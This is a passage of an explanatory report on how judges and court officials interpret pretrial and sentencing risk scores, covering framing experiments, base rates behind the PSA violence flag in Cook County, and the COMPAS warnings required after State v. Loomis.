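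Slovic and colleagues also found that clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale let them distinguish more finely among small ones. This is a reason for caution about the absolute figures in the Pennsylvania experiment, where the scale put everything under 10% in a single band. It matters less for comparing estimates before and after officials saw the score, because they used the same scale both times.

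People can also respond differently to the same risk depending on whether it is described by the bad outcome or the good one, which is called a framing effect. Ruback and colleagues cite a study by Scurich and John (2011) in which people were more likely to favour committing someone to hospital when told he was 26% likely to be violent than when told he was 74% likely to be nonviolent. Ruback and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, a tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains.

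Tests with court officials have not shown either effect so far. The closest to the work with clinicians is a University of Alabama dissertation, *Communicating violence risk*, on civil commitment, the procedure for confining a mentally ill person who may be dangerous. A national sample of 403 judges each read one of ten case descriptions. Some descriptions gave the risk as a label, some as a probability and some as a frequency, and none of these formats led to stricter rulings than the others. The judges rated labels as the most useful evidence, even though labels leave the most room for disagreement about how large the risk is.

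Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, tested both effects on 246 people who work in pretrial courts, including judges, magistrates, prosecutors and pretrial services staff. Participants read about a man accused of stealing from a pawn shop and recommended detention, release with conditions or release without conditions. The researchers randomly varied four things:

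- whether the risk appeared as a percentage ("a 10% chance of being rearrested") or a frequency ("1 in 10 people like this person are rearrested")
- whether the report gave the chance of failure or the chance of success, meaning that the man would come to court and stay out of trouble
- whether the figure corresponded to a low or a high risk, though the report did not use those words
- whether the man was Black or White

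Neither the format nor the framing made a significant difference to the recommendations. The level of risk did, as Zottola and her colleague Kamiya Stewart explained in the Policy Research podcast *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don't Add Up* (2023). Officials who saw the higher figure were more likely to attach conditions to the man's release, so the lack of a format effect can't be due to officials ignoring the number altogether. They could tell a low figure from a high one without a label, and they reacted in much the same way however the report expressed it.

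The experiment could still have missed a modest effect, because each comparison had only about 123 people per wording. If about half of officials would attach conditions, an experiment this size would detect a true difference of 10 percentage points only about a third of the time. It would be much more likely to detect a difference of 20 points.

The type of crime may matter too. "1 in 10" might be frightening when it refers to psychiatric patients who attack people, but another theft or a missed hearing gives readers little to picture. This can't explain the result for the 403 judges, whose cases concerned violence. So the evidence that frequencies don't make judges stricter is fairly good, while the evidence on framing comes from one experiment about a theft. Judges might still detain more people if a report is worded "26% likely to be violent" rather than "74% likely to be nonviolent".

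The man's race affected how officials used the figure. A higher risk made them more likely to choose conditions when he was White, but most recommended conditions at both levels of risk when he was Black. Changing the format did not remove this difference. Zottola and Stewart suggest racial bias as one explanation. As with the sentences for the labourer and the technician, the recommendations alone can't show whether officials judged the Black man to be a higher risk or applied a lower threshold for recommending conditions to him.

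Zottola and Stewart still favour reporting the chance of success. They point out that an organisation that helps courts introduce a widely used pretrial instrument recommends it, and they hope it will reduce the stigma attached to defendants. These are reasons to choose respectful wording when the choice makes no detectable difference to decisions, and they don't depend on judges understanding a chance of success any better.

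All these comparisons change only how the risk is expressed. The results can be different when one format gives the reader information that another leaves out. Evaluators can report a score on the Static-99R, an instrument for people convicted of sexual offences, as a category, as a comparison with other offenders, or as the percentage of offenders with that score who reoffended. According to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, an experiment by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) found that people perceived the same score differently depending on which format they read. Such differences need not be irrational. "Four times the average risk" means 4% if the average is 1% and 40% if the average is 10%, so a reader who sees only the comparison has to guess the percentage.

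### A single figure or a range

A single figure such as 40% can look more certain than it is, and a range might correct this. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers a case in which the defendant's risk was 30%, 40%, 50% or "30–50%". The charge was violent in half of the versions. Participants said whether they would release the defendant or recommend release, and how likely they were to do so.

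A range can mean two different things. One is how precisely the developers know the rearrest rate for the whole group of defendants with a given score. Suppose police rearrested 40 of 100 past defendants with a certain score. The observed rate is 40%, but another 100 defendants with the same score would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% confidence interval, which allows for this chance variation, runs from about 30% to 50%. With 1,000 past cases and the same rate, the interval would shrink to between 37% and 43%.

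Alternatively, the developers may know the group's rate well but also know that its members differ in risk. For example, half may have a 30% risk and the other half 50%. Collecting more cases would not narrow this range, but learning more about the defendant might, if it shows which half he belongs to.

Without such facts, a judge's best estimate is about 40% in both situations, so if she detains people only when their risk is above 45%, she should release him in both. Using 50% to be safe would mean jailing people whose average risk is below her own threshold. She may reasonably go higher than 40% if the range reflects a mixed group and she has good evidence that he resembles its riskier members. A range that reflects only a small sample is not in itself evidence that he is riskier than average.

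Rodriguez and colleagues found that how the risk was presented did not affect decisions, whether or not the charge was violent. Rodriguez's earlier account of the same study, *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, reports that the range did not affect how participants appraised the risk either. If many participants had treated the top of the range as a warning, the range should have made them more cautious, but there was no sign that it did.

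But the single figures seem to have made no detectable difference either, so the result for the range is hard to interpret. If officials treat a 30% risk and a 50% risk alike, they will treat "30–50%" the same way, whatever they think a range means. Perhaps most of them had thresholds outside this span, so every version led to the same decision. Or they may have paid little attention to the figure. When Rodriguez asked participants to explain their decisions, many mentioned the defendant's risk but few cited the actual value. The 2025 paper concludes that decision-makers either interpreted the value subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk.

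The sample also limits what we can conclude from the experiment. About 75 people saw each of the four versions of the risk, and Rodriguez warns that the experiment could have missed small effects. The largest group of participants were defence lawyers, whose job is to argue for release whether the risk is 30% or 50%. A better test of ranges would use judges, and risks far enough apart to change some of their decisions.

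### A report for one defendant

At a first hearing, a judge may have very little time to read a report. Zottola and Stewart say that the whole hearing typically lasts one to five minutes, often with the defendant on a video call from jail. Full scoring sheets and graphs could go on a second page for the lawyers. The first page might contain something like the following, based on the New Mexico figures for the PSA:

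> **This defendant scored 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 for risk of missing court.** Of 1,200 defendants with this score in two New Mexico districts, 37% missed a court date and 63% did not. The rate for such defendants is probably between 34% and 39%. The figures cover the time until each case closed, which averaged 114 days across all scores. Courts supervised about four in ten defendants in the full sample. The score does not count work, housing or family ties.

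A real report would first have to exclude any defendants who stayed in jail, which the New Mexico sample may not have done.

The evidence supports giving the rate as well as the score, because officials in the pawn-shop experiment responded to a figure without needing a label. A percentage seems as good as a frequency. Stating both outcomes avoids a choice between the two framings, but Zottola and colleagues compared the framings with each other and did not test how judges respond when they see both.

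The interval comes with an explanation because a judge shown only "34–39%" would have to guess what kind of range it was. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, mentions the confidence intervals that one instrument attaches to its rates, and argues that without such information a court may struggle to decide how much risk justifies detention. The experiment with ranges did not settle whether judges would use the interval correctly.

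Slobogin thinks courts should apply the ordinary rules of evidence to expert predictions. A court would then have to settle the questions about event, period and population before admitting a figure. If a statute allows confinement only for people who may commit serious violence, the chance of an arrest for any crime is not relevant. Nor is a rate measured over several years if the judge is deciding about a few months in jail. Slobogin also wants the rate checked regularly, because policing and the local population change, and he would bar experts from calling someone "likely" to reoffend unless they can support the word with data.

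These requirements make legal and statistical sense, but none of the experiments with court officials varied the event, the period or the comparison group to see whether readers noticed. The last sentence of the sample report is also untested. It is meant to help judges adjust for facts the score leaves out, such as a steady job, without counting a long criminal record twice. But it might instead encourage them to ignore the score whenever they know anything about the defendant's family.

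Ruback and colleagues could not have found out whether officials overlook the period, because they told everyone to think about three years.

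## The violence flag in the Public Safety Assessment and the problem of rare outcomes

Most of the experiments with number formats gave officials a percentage, but a judge who uses the PSA usually gets only two scores from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

All three results come from different combinations of the same nine facts. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, four count towards the failure-to-appear score, seven towards the score for new criminal activity and five towards the violence flag. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PSA Scoring Grids* lists these points for the flag:

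| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| The current charge is violent | 2, or 3 if he is under 21 |
| He already had a charge pending | 1 |
| He has an earlier conviction of any kind | 1 |
| He has earlier convictions for violence | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |

A 20-year-old charged with robbery, with another charge pending and an old conviction for theft, gets five of the seven possible points. The instrument converts the total to a scale and then to a flag or no flag, so the judge sees the same flag for a person just over the cut-off as for a person with all seven points.

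The current charge counts towards the flag but not towards the other two scores. A judge who is already worried by a robbery charge and then sees the flag may count the robbery twice.

A local table, called the decision-making framework, then turns the results into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the framework recommended release without conditions for people with the lowest scores, supervision for those in the middle and detention for those at the top. The recommendation therefore reflects the view of whoever wrote the framework about how much risk justifies detention, and the judge may not share that view.

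In *Triage Score* (2026), Imai, Shin and colleagues report that a judge receives the three results, the nine inputs, the events in the defendant's record that produced them, and the recommendation. *PSA Requirements* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022) asks that every report include the inputs and the three results. Neither list includes the observed rate, the share of past defendants with the same result who went on to miss court or face a new arrest. The Media Mobilizing Project interviewed officials about pretrial instruments and found that some jurisdictions gave judges only a risk level and a recommendation.

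A presentation for courts, the Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, explains that the flag marks the few defendants who pose an "elevated risk" of violence. A judge cannot tell from this phrase how high the risk is.

### The Cook County figures

*How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, a 2019 article from the American news site The Appeal, reported that 99% of the people in Cook County who had a violence flag and were released before trial faced no new charge of violence. The article used data that the county's circuit court had published that May. The court was evaluating a September 2017 order that told judges to avoid money bail and impose the least restrictive conditions they could.

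The data cover felony defendants from October 2017 to December 2018. The court's press release, *Chief Judge Evans releases bail reform report*, counted 24,504 people released, of whom 147, or 0.6%, faced a new violent charge. *Does Bail Reform Increase Crime* (Cassell and Fowles, 2020), a critical reanalysis by a law professor and an economist, reports that 1,038 of the people released had a violence flag, or 40.2% of all flagged defendants. That implies that about 2,580 defendants were flagged and more than 1,500 of them stayed in jail.

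One per cent of the 1,038 people with a flag is about ten people. The other 137 or so people with new violent charges were among the roughly 23,500 without a flag, a rate of just under 0.6%. The 99% in the headline is therefore not very informative by itself, because over 99% of people without a flag also had no new violent charge. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence against the flag, which had marked only about ten of the 147 people with new violent charges.

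Ten is also a very small number to draw conclusions from. Allowing for chance, the true rate for flagged people could have been from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so they may have been three times as dangerous as the others or no more dangerous.

### What rarity does to a flag

How well a flag works is separate from how rare the event is. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people and police later arrest 30 of them for violence. The flag had marked 12 of those 30 and 97 of the other 970.

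| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 12 | 97 | 109 | 11% |
| No flag | 18 | 873 | 891 | 2% |
| Everyone | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |

The flag helps predict violent arrests, since flagged people have a new violent arrest at more than five times the rate of unflagged people. Its AUC is 0.65, within the range that Desmarais and colleagues found for pretrial instruments. Yet nearly nine in ten flagged people have no new violent arrest, and most new violent arrests are of unflagged people.

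The reason is that the people who will not be violent outnumber the others by 32 to 1. The flag wrongly marks only 10% of them, but 10% of 970 is a lot more than 40% of 30. If s is the share of future violent arrestees that the flag marks, f the share of everyone else that it marks, and b the base rate, the rate among flagged people is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

The next table keeps s at 40% and f at 10% and changes only the base rate.

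| Base rate | Rate with a flag | Rate without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 14% |
| 3% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The AUC is 0.65 in every row. At Cook County's recorded base rate, even this fairly good flag would lead to the headline that almost 98% of flagged people did nothing violent. For half of the flagged people to have a violent arrest at a base rate of 3%, the flag would have to mark the same 12 of the 30 people who have one, but only 12 of the other 970. A flag based on five facts about a person's age, charges and record is unlikely to be that accurate.

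A judge who hears only that flagged people are "five times as likely" to be arrested for violence also needs the base rate, and sometimes the multiple itself is wrong. Training materials in Kentucky claimed that flagged people were 17 times as likely to commit violence, although a study of more than 160,000 released defendants had found a violent arrest rate of 3% among flagged people and 1% overall. A spokesperson told The Appeal that the figure was a mistake. A judge who reasoned correctly from that figure and the overall rate would have put a flagged person's risk at 17% rather than 3%.

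### Whether the flag leads to detention

Critics argue that judges who see a warning of violence without a rate may imagine a much larger danger than the data support. Sharlyn Grace of the Chicago Community Bond Fund told The Appeal that inflated fears were common among judges and lawyers, and that defence lawyers hardly ever contested a high score because they did not know what the categories meant. Several experts on risk assessment, also quoted in the article, wrote that a tool calibrated to be as accurate as possible would "simply predict that every person is unlikely to commit a violent crime".

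The court replied that it had trained its judges and sent them quarterly reports on new criminal activity among the people they released. The reports included those people's PSA scores, so the judges may have had some of the relevant rates, though in a separate document. Bail hearings there often took less than a minute, which left judges little time to look up the rates.

Only 40.2% of flagged defendants were released, compared with about 80% of all felony defendants. This fits the critics' account, but the charge could explain much of the gap. The release rate for defendants charged with a violent crime was also low, at 46.5%. A violent charge adds more points to the flag than any other fact, so many defendants must be in both groups, and judges might have jailed them even without the flag.

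The flag alone did not determine whether defendants got out of jail. In the 15 months before the 2017 order, 33.6% of flagged defendants got out, and the share rose by nearly seven points after the chief judge changed the rules on bail. A low score does not guarantee release either. Illinois has since abolished cash bail, but Cook County still uses the PSA. WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026) reports that court-watchers saw judges order jail or electronic monitoring for 80.4% of low-scoring defendants. Those defendants were probably unusual, because a detention hearing takes place only if a prosecutor asks for one (Coalition to End Money Bond, 2026). Randomised trials are a better way to find out how the PSA affects decisions, and a later section describes them.

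Critics argue more convincingly that judges need the rate to decide whether detention is justified. By the rule p > D/H, a judge who detains people at a risk of 11% is treating the violent crime as more than nine times as harmful as the detention. At 1%, she is treating it as more than a hundred times as harmful. Many people would accept that for a murder, but fewer would for a robbery in which nobody was hurt. Mayson's proposed "parity principle" holds that if a 3% risk of violence would not justify locking up someone who faces no charge, it should not justify locking up a defendant either. She would keep the instruments but have them show probabilities clearly, partly to help people see how low the risk usually is.

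### Replies in defence of the flag

One reply is that a judge has to choose between defendants, so relative risk matters even when every absolute risk is low. Suppose the court in the example has room to jail 109 of the 1,000 people. Jailing the flagged people would prevent 12 violent arrests, compared with about three if the court picked people at random. That is a good argument for using the flag to decide whom to jail first, but it does not help decide how many people to jail.

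Cassell and Fowles add that small rates produce many victims when a court releases thousands of people. They estimate, after correcting for a shorter follow-up period, that violent crimes by released defendants rose from 143 to 190 after the Cook County order. The court released 291 more flagged people after the order than before it. At a rate of 1%, those 291 people would account for about three of the 47 additional crimes.

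Defenders can also point to selective labels, since judges may jail the most dangerous flagged people. The same problem affected the instrument's development. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says the developers could use only about half of their 1.5 million cases, because in the others the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. In Cook County, the flagged people who were jailed would have needed a violent charge rate of about 18%, if released, to bring the rate for all flagged people up to the 11% in the example. Judges would have to be remarkably good at spotting danger to produce a gap between that 18% and the 1% among those released, but the data don't rule it out.

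If selection were the main explanation, courts that release more people should have higher rates among those they flag. The Appeal collected figures from several places.

| Where | Group | New violent arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to build the PSA | Highest violence score | 7% |
| Kentucky, 2013–2014 | Flagged | 3% |
| Cook County, 2017–2018 | Flagged | 1% |
| New Jersey, 2018 report | Highest risk category | 14% |

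A court official in New Jersey attributed the state's high rate partly to its release of 96% of defendants. But Kentucky had a higher rate than Cook County even though it released a smaller share of defendants, only 69%. Part of the difference may come from what each place counted. The PSA predicts arrests, whereas Cook County counted charges.

Cook County also defined violence narrowly, including murder, attempted murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated battery, but not simple assault or domestic battery. The observation period was 154 days, and the court counted only a person's first new charge, so a man charged with theft, released again and then charged with murder did not count as violent. The *Chicago Tribune* found 21 people charged with killing someone while on bail, whereas the court's study had reported three. *Why Bail Reform is Safe and Effective* (Austin and Naro-Ware,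 2020) reports that the newspaper, using a broader definition of violence, put the share of released defendants with a new violent charge at 2.4%. A later study by Loyola University Chicago found 3%, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Cook County bail reform had no effect on new criminal activity*.

Official records miss other violence. Cassell and Fowles cite the *Tribune*'s finding that prosecutors dropped 70% of aggravated domestic battery cases in 2018, up from 56% in 2016. They suspect that released defendants were frightening their victims into silence. The PSA also leaves out protective orders, which a judge might reasonably treat as a warning sign.

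This reply is right about the 0.6% figure, which is clearly too low as an estimate of all violence. It is a weaker defense of the flag, because a broader count also adds violence by people without a flag, and the broader figures do not separate the two groups. If both rates rose fivefold, in line with the Loyola result, about 5% of flagged people and 3% of the others would have a new violent case, so 95% of flagged people would still not have one.

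### Later tests and the form of the flag

Researchers in New Mexico have tested the flag repeatedly, with poor results. Severson and colleagues report that a 2021 validation in Bernalillo County found an AUC of 0.57 for violence and 0.64 for each of the other two outcomes. If a flag with an AUC of 0.57 marked 10% of the people who were not arrested for violence, it would mark 24% of those who were. If 3% of people overall were arrested for violence, the rate would be about 7% among flagged people and 2.5% among the rest.

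Severson and Ferguson, in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, repeated the test on 22,387 felony cases. The flag again performed poorly, particularly for Black defendants, and the defendant's age had almost no relationship with new violence, although the instrument gives points for it. Severson and Ferguson suggest that the outcome's rarity and the yes-or-no format may explain these results. Rarity does not lower an AUC directly, as the example shows, but it leaves developers with few violent cases for working out the right weights. The format does more direct harm because it discards differences among people on the same side of the cut-off.

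The format has changed little. Under the 2022 requirements, courts must report violence as "the presence or absence of a flag", and the current official description still uses one. A finer scale already underlies the flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that in a test in Pierce County, Washington, more than 90% of people scored between 1 and 3 on this violence scale. Courts could show judges a person's score on the scale and the local rate of violent arrest among people with that score.

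Severson and colleagues recommended in 2025 that judges get more information about uncertainty, especially for violence. A court would need many cases to provide it. After releasing 1,038 flagged defendants over 15 months, Cook County could have told its judges only that the rate of new violent charges among them, under the county's narrow definition, was probably between 0.5% and 2%.

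## COMPAS scores and the Wisconsin court's written warning

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, as long as every report containing them included a written warning listing the instrument's limitations. Researchers have since tested that warning on people with jury experience.

Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge could still consider the dismissed charges. The judge also had a presentence report, which showed Loomis's COMPAS scores as bars on a scale from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three risks measured, which were misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime.

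Corrections officials had warned in the report that the scores should not decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in the sentence. The judge then ruled out probation, partly because Loomis's record, his past behaviour under supervision and the risk assessment suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

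### Three objections and a limited permission

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the scores had violated his constitutional right to due process in three ways.

Loomis first argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because Northpointe, the company that developed the tool, kept its weights secret. The court answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check its 21 answers about his past, such as the one listing 12 earlier arrests. He could therefore correct a wrong arrest count, but he could not find out whether COMPAS gives arrests too much weight.

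The defendant also argued that a sentence should depend on the individual, whereas COMPAS compares him with a group. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise this problem, but it thought the score could help a judge who weighed it with other evidence.

Finally, Loomis objected to the use of sex in the calculation. Because the method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought COMPAS treated it as a risk factor, while the state thought COMPAS only compared men with other men. The court decided that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

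The court upheld the sentence and set rules for later cases. A judge may use the score to help divert low-risk people from prison, to choose the conditions of supervision, and to help decide, as one factor, whether a person can live safely in the community. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" a COMPAS score but may not "rely" on it.

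These rules are hard to apply. When the choice is between prison and probation, a judge who decides that someone can't live safely under supervision has in effect decided to imprison him. Loomis's judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. That may be true, but nobody can check it, and a judge may not know how much a score has influenced him.

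The sentencing judge also said he had used the scores to corroborate his other findings. According to the developer's guide, which the court cited, COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. A judge who treats a high score as independent support therefore counts the defendant's 12 arrests twice.

### The five cautions

The court required a written notice that states the limits on using the scores and gives five cautions, each against a mistake a judge might otherwise make.

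| Caution | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
| The developer has kept the weights and the calculation secret | Assuming that the defence or the court has been able to check the method |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | Reading a high score as a finding about this particular person |
| Some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk | Assuming that errors affect all racial groups equally |
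| COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and the instrument needs regular updating | Assuming that the score fits people in Wisconsin today |
| The developers designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole | Treating a high score as a reason for a longer sentence |

An example from Wisconsin's corrections department illustrates the second caution. The department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge who sees a high violence score could easily assume that he has committed one.

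But judges can easily take this caution too far. Any probability for one person comes from what happened to other people like him, and a judge's hunch comes from earlier defendants too. If 40% of people with a certain score reoffend and the judge knows nothing else about a defendant, 40% is her best estimate for him. The caution should lead her to ask how he differs from the group, but she might instead conclude that the score is irrelevant to him.

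The cautions give a judge reasons to distrust a COMPAS score, but none would help her work out what a score of 8 means. They don't include the rate of reoffending at each score or indicate how far she should adjust the number. An expert witness for Loomis had testified that judges did not even know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, yet the court refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief explaining it.

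The law professor Danielle Citron had another reason for expecting the warning to have little effect. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes her view that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

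### The dispute over Broward County

The caution about minority offenders refers to a dispute that began seven weeks before the ruling. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later criminal records. It reported that, among people who did not commit new crimes, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The opposite error, a low-risk label for someone who later reoffended, was more common for white defendants.

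Northpointe's researchers disputed the analysis, arguing that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, so the score meant the same thing for both groups.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that both sides could be right. In the invented example below, a court scores 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants. In both groups, the police later rearrest 60% of those labeled high risk and 30% of those labeled low risk.

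| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High label | 600 | 300 |
| High label and rearrested | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Low label | 400 | 700 |
| Low label and rearrested | 120 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Base rate of rearrest | 48% | 39% |
| High label among people not rearrested | 240 of 520 (46%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| Low label among people rearrested | 120 of 480 (25%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

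A Black defendant who is not rearrested is more than twice as likely as a white one to have received a high label. Statisticians call the share of people not rearrested who had received a high label the false positive rate. It is higher for Black defendants here because a larger share of them receive the high label, and 40% of people with that label, of either race, are not rearrested.

Chouldechova's result follows from the formula for the violence flag in the previous section. Let b again be the base rate, s the share of future arrestees with a high label, and f the false positive rate. If v is the share of high-label people who are rearrested, rearranging the formula gives

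f = s × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v.

In the example, v is 60% for both groups, but b / (1 − b) is 0.92 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so the two groups can't have both the same f and the same s. Both could match only if the instrument's high label were never wrong, or if it never gave a high label to anyone who was later rearrested.

A court could make the false positive rates equal by using a different cut-off for each race. But in this example the "high" label would then mean a different risk of rearrest for each race, and a judge who did not know this would misread it.

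Northpointe measured what share of people labeled high risk went on to reoffend, which is what a judge who sees the label wants to know. ProPublica measured how often people who did not reoffend had been labeled high risk anyway, which is the concern of a defendant who will not reoffend. Northpointe's figures are more useful for the judge's prediction, but they don't show whether it is fair for this error to be more common in one group than in another.

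The court's caution does not distinguish between these questions, so a judge might respond by mentally lowering every Black defendant's score. In the example this would be a mistake, because the rearrest rate is 60% for both groups. Lowering the scores might be right if the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, since equal rearrest rates could then hide unequal rates of crime. Rearrest data alone can't show whether this is happening, and a judge can't work out the right adjustment from the caution.

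### Testing the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the court's written warning on 878 American lay people with jury experience. They considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The participants saw a machine prediction, estimated the chance of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail.

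The court's warnings changed participants' estimates and how confident they felt, but had no detectable effect on their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the people who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made little difference, even when the researchers added that machine predictions were not very accurate. Showing the prediction without first asking for an unaided decision didn't help either, and neither did including more violent cases.

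The participants may have understood the warnings and taken them seriously without changing their estimates enough to cross their decision thresholds.

The researchers eventually made participants less willing to follow the advice by combining strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. But participants then became less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth.

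A general warning is poorly suited to preventing this. The same five cautions appear with every score, so they don't help a judge identify which scores are wrong. A judge who becomes more sceptical of every score will reject good predictions along with bad ones, unless she has another way to tell them apart.

### How much lay people follow the advice

An earlier experiment suggests that people relied little on risk predictions to begin with, so a warning could not reduce that reliance much. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 lay people to predict whether each of 50 real defendants from Broward County would commit another crime within two years. Participants made a first prediction after reading the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. They then saw the prediction of a computer program, which the researchers had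 built to be about as accurate as COMPAS, and could change their own.

Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. This figure understates the advice's influence, because participants had already agreed with the program in 72% of cases. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%.

The program's predictions were correct for 68% of defendants. Participants were correct 60.2% of the time before they saw its prediction and 61.6% afterwards. These figures imply that when a participant and the program disagreed, the program was correct about 64% of the time, so participants would have done better by following it more often.

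The researchers had told participants about the 68% in the instructions and again with every case, but not about their own 60%. An accuracy of 68% sounds poor to people who don't know that their own is lower. The Wisconsin cautions similarly list the weaknesses of COMPAS but not those of a judge's unaided prediction.

Measured by the percentage fall in disagreements, the program's predictions of a new crime influenced participants at least as much as its predictions of no new crime. When it predicted a new crime, its advice reduced the number of disagreements by 26%, from 309 to 229. When it predicted no new crime, the number fell by 18%, from 1,149 to 939. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that predictions of no new crime had more influence, because 260 of the 390 changes participants made were in that direction. But participants had been much more pessimistic than the program, which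 gave them more opportunities to change that way.

In two further studies, participants followed the advice more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions or told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. They evidently understood the program's predictions but did not fully believe them. Each version had only 20 participants, though, so the researchers could have missed moderate effects.

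Another reason for the small gains is that COMPAS scores added little to what their readers already knew. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. They also found that a simple linear formula was as accurate as COMPAS, which collects 137 facts about a person.

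That comparison may have made lay people look better at prediction than they are. Yale Scientific describes a follow-up in which researchers gave participants more detailed profiles, lowered the rate of reoffending among the cases to match that of violent crime, and stopped telling participants after each case whether they were right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that algorithms generally beat people when conditions differed from those of the original study. The gap was especially large without feedback, which judges seldom get.

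### When a score changes the decision threshold

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports online experiments on pretrial release and lending. Participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. They also showed racial bias in using its predictions. To follow a warning about a score, readers must match their trust to the score's quality, which these participants could not do.

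Two years later the same researchers published *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, an experiment with 2,140 lay people. This time they studied decisions as well as predictions. In the pretrial cases, participants' willingness to detain rose with the risk they perceived, and it rose more steeply for those who saw a risk score than for those who didn't.

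This effect can occur even when people read the number correctly, because a score can influence the threshold t as well as the estimate p. Two people may both believe that a defendant has a 40% chance of rearrest, but the one who has just seen a risk score may give that belief more weight and the defendant's job or family less. This may be why risk information reversed judges' treatment of the labourer and the technician. If so, a more accurate or better explained score would not necessarily produce better decisions. The Wisconsin court's rule that the score must not determine the sentence addresses this danger, but none of the court's five cautions mentions it.

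### From online participants to judges

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis via Crowdsourcing Studies*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) examined how much the design of such experiments affects their results. Their lay participants often predicted that someone would be rearrested even when they put the chance well below 50%. A "yes" may therefore mean "I wouldn't risk it" rather than "more likely than not", which is a problem for any study that asks only for yes-or-no predictions.

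Many experiments ask participants for a prediction before showing them the score and again afterwards. Predicting first might make people stick to their initial answer, while seeing the score at once might keep them too close to it. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that participants anchored on the instrument's predictions. This agrees with the bail experiment, where the warnings did not change decisions, whether or not participants first decided without the advice.

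Participants also spent less than ten seconds on most cases. That seems very different from sentencing, where a judge may have a long report and hear from both lawyers. It is closer to bail hearings that last under a minute.

A larger difference, found by Fogliato and colleagues, is that judges' decisions depended partly on matters unrelated to the chance of rearrest, whereas participants' predictions did not. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked for predictions because lay people vary in their attitudes to detention. They also avoided using judges, whose experience and local customs would have been hard to separate from the effect of the advice. Those are good reasons for the design, but a figure such as 7.6% therefore doesn't measure how often a score would change a judge's sentence.

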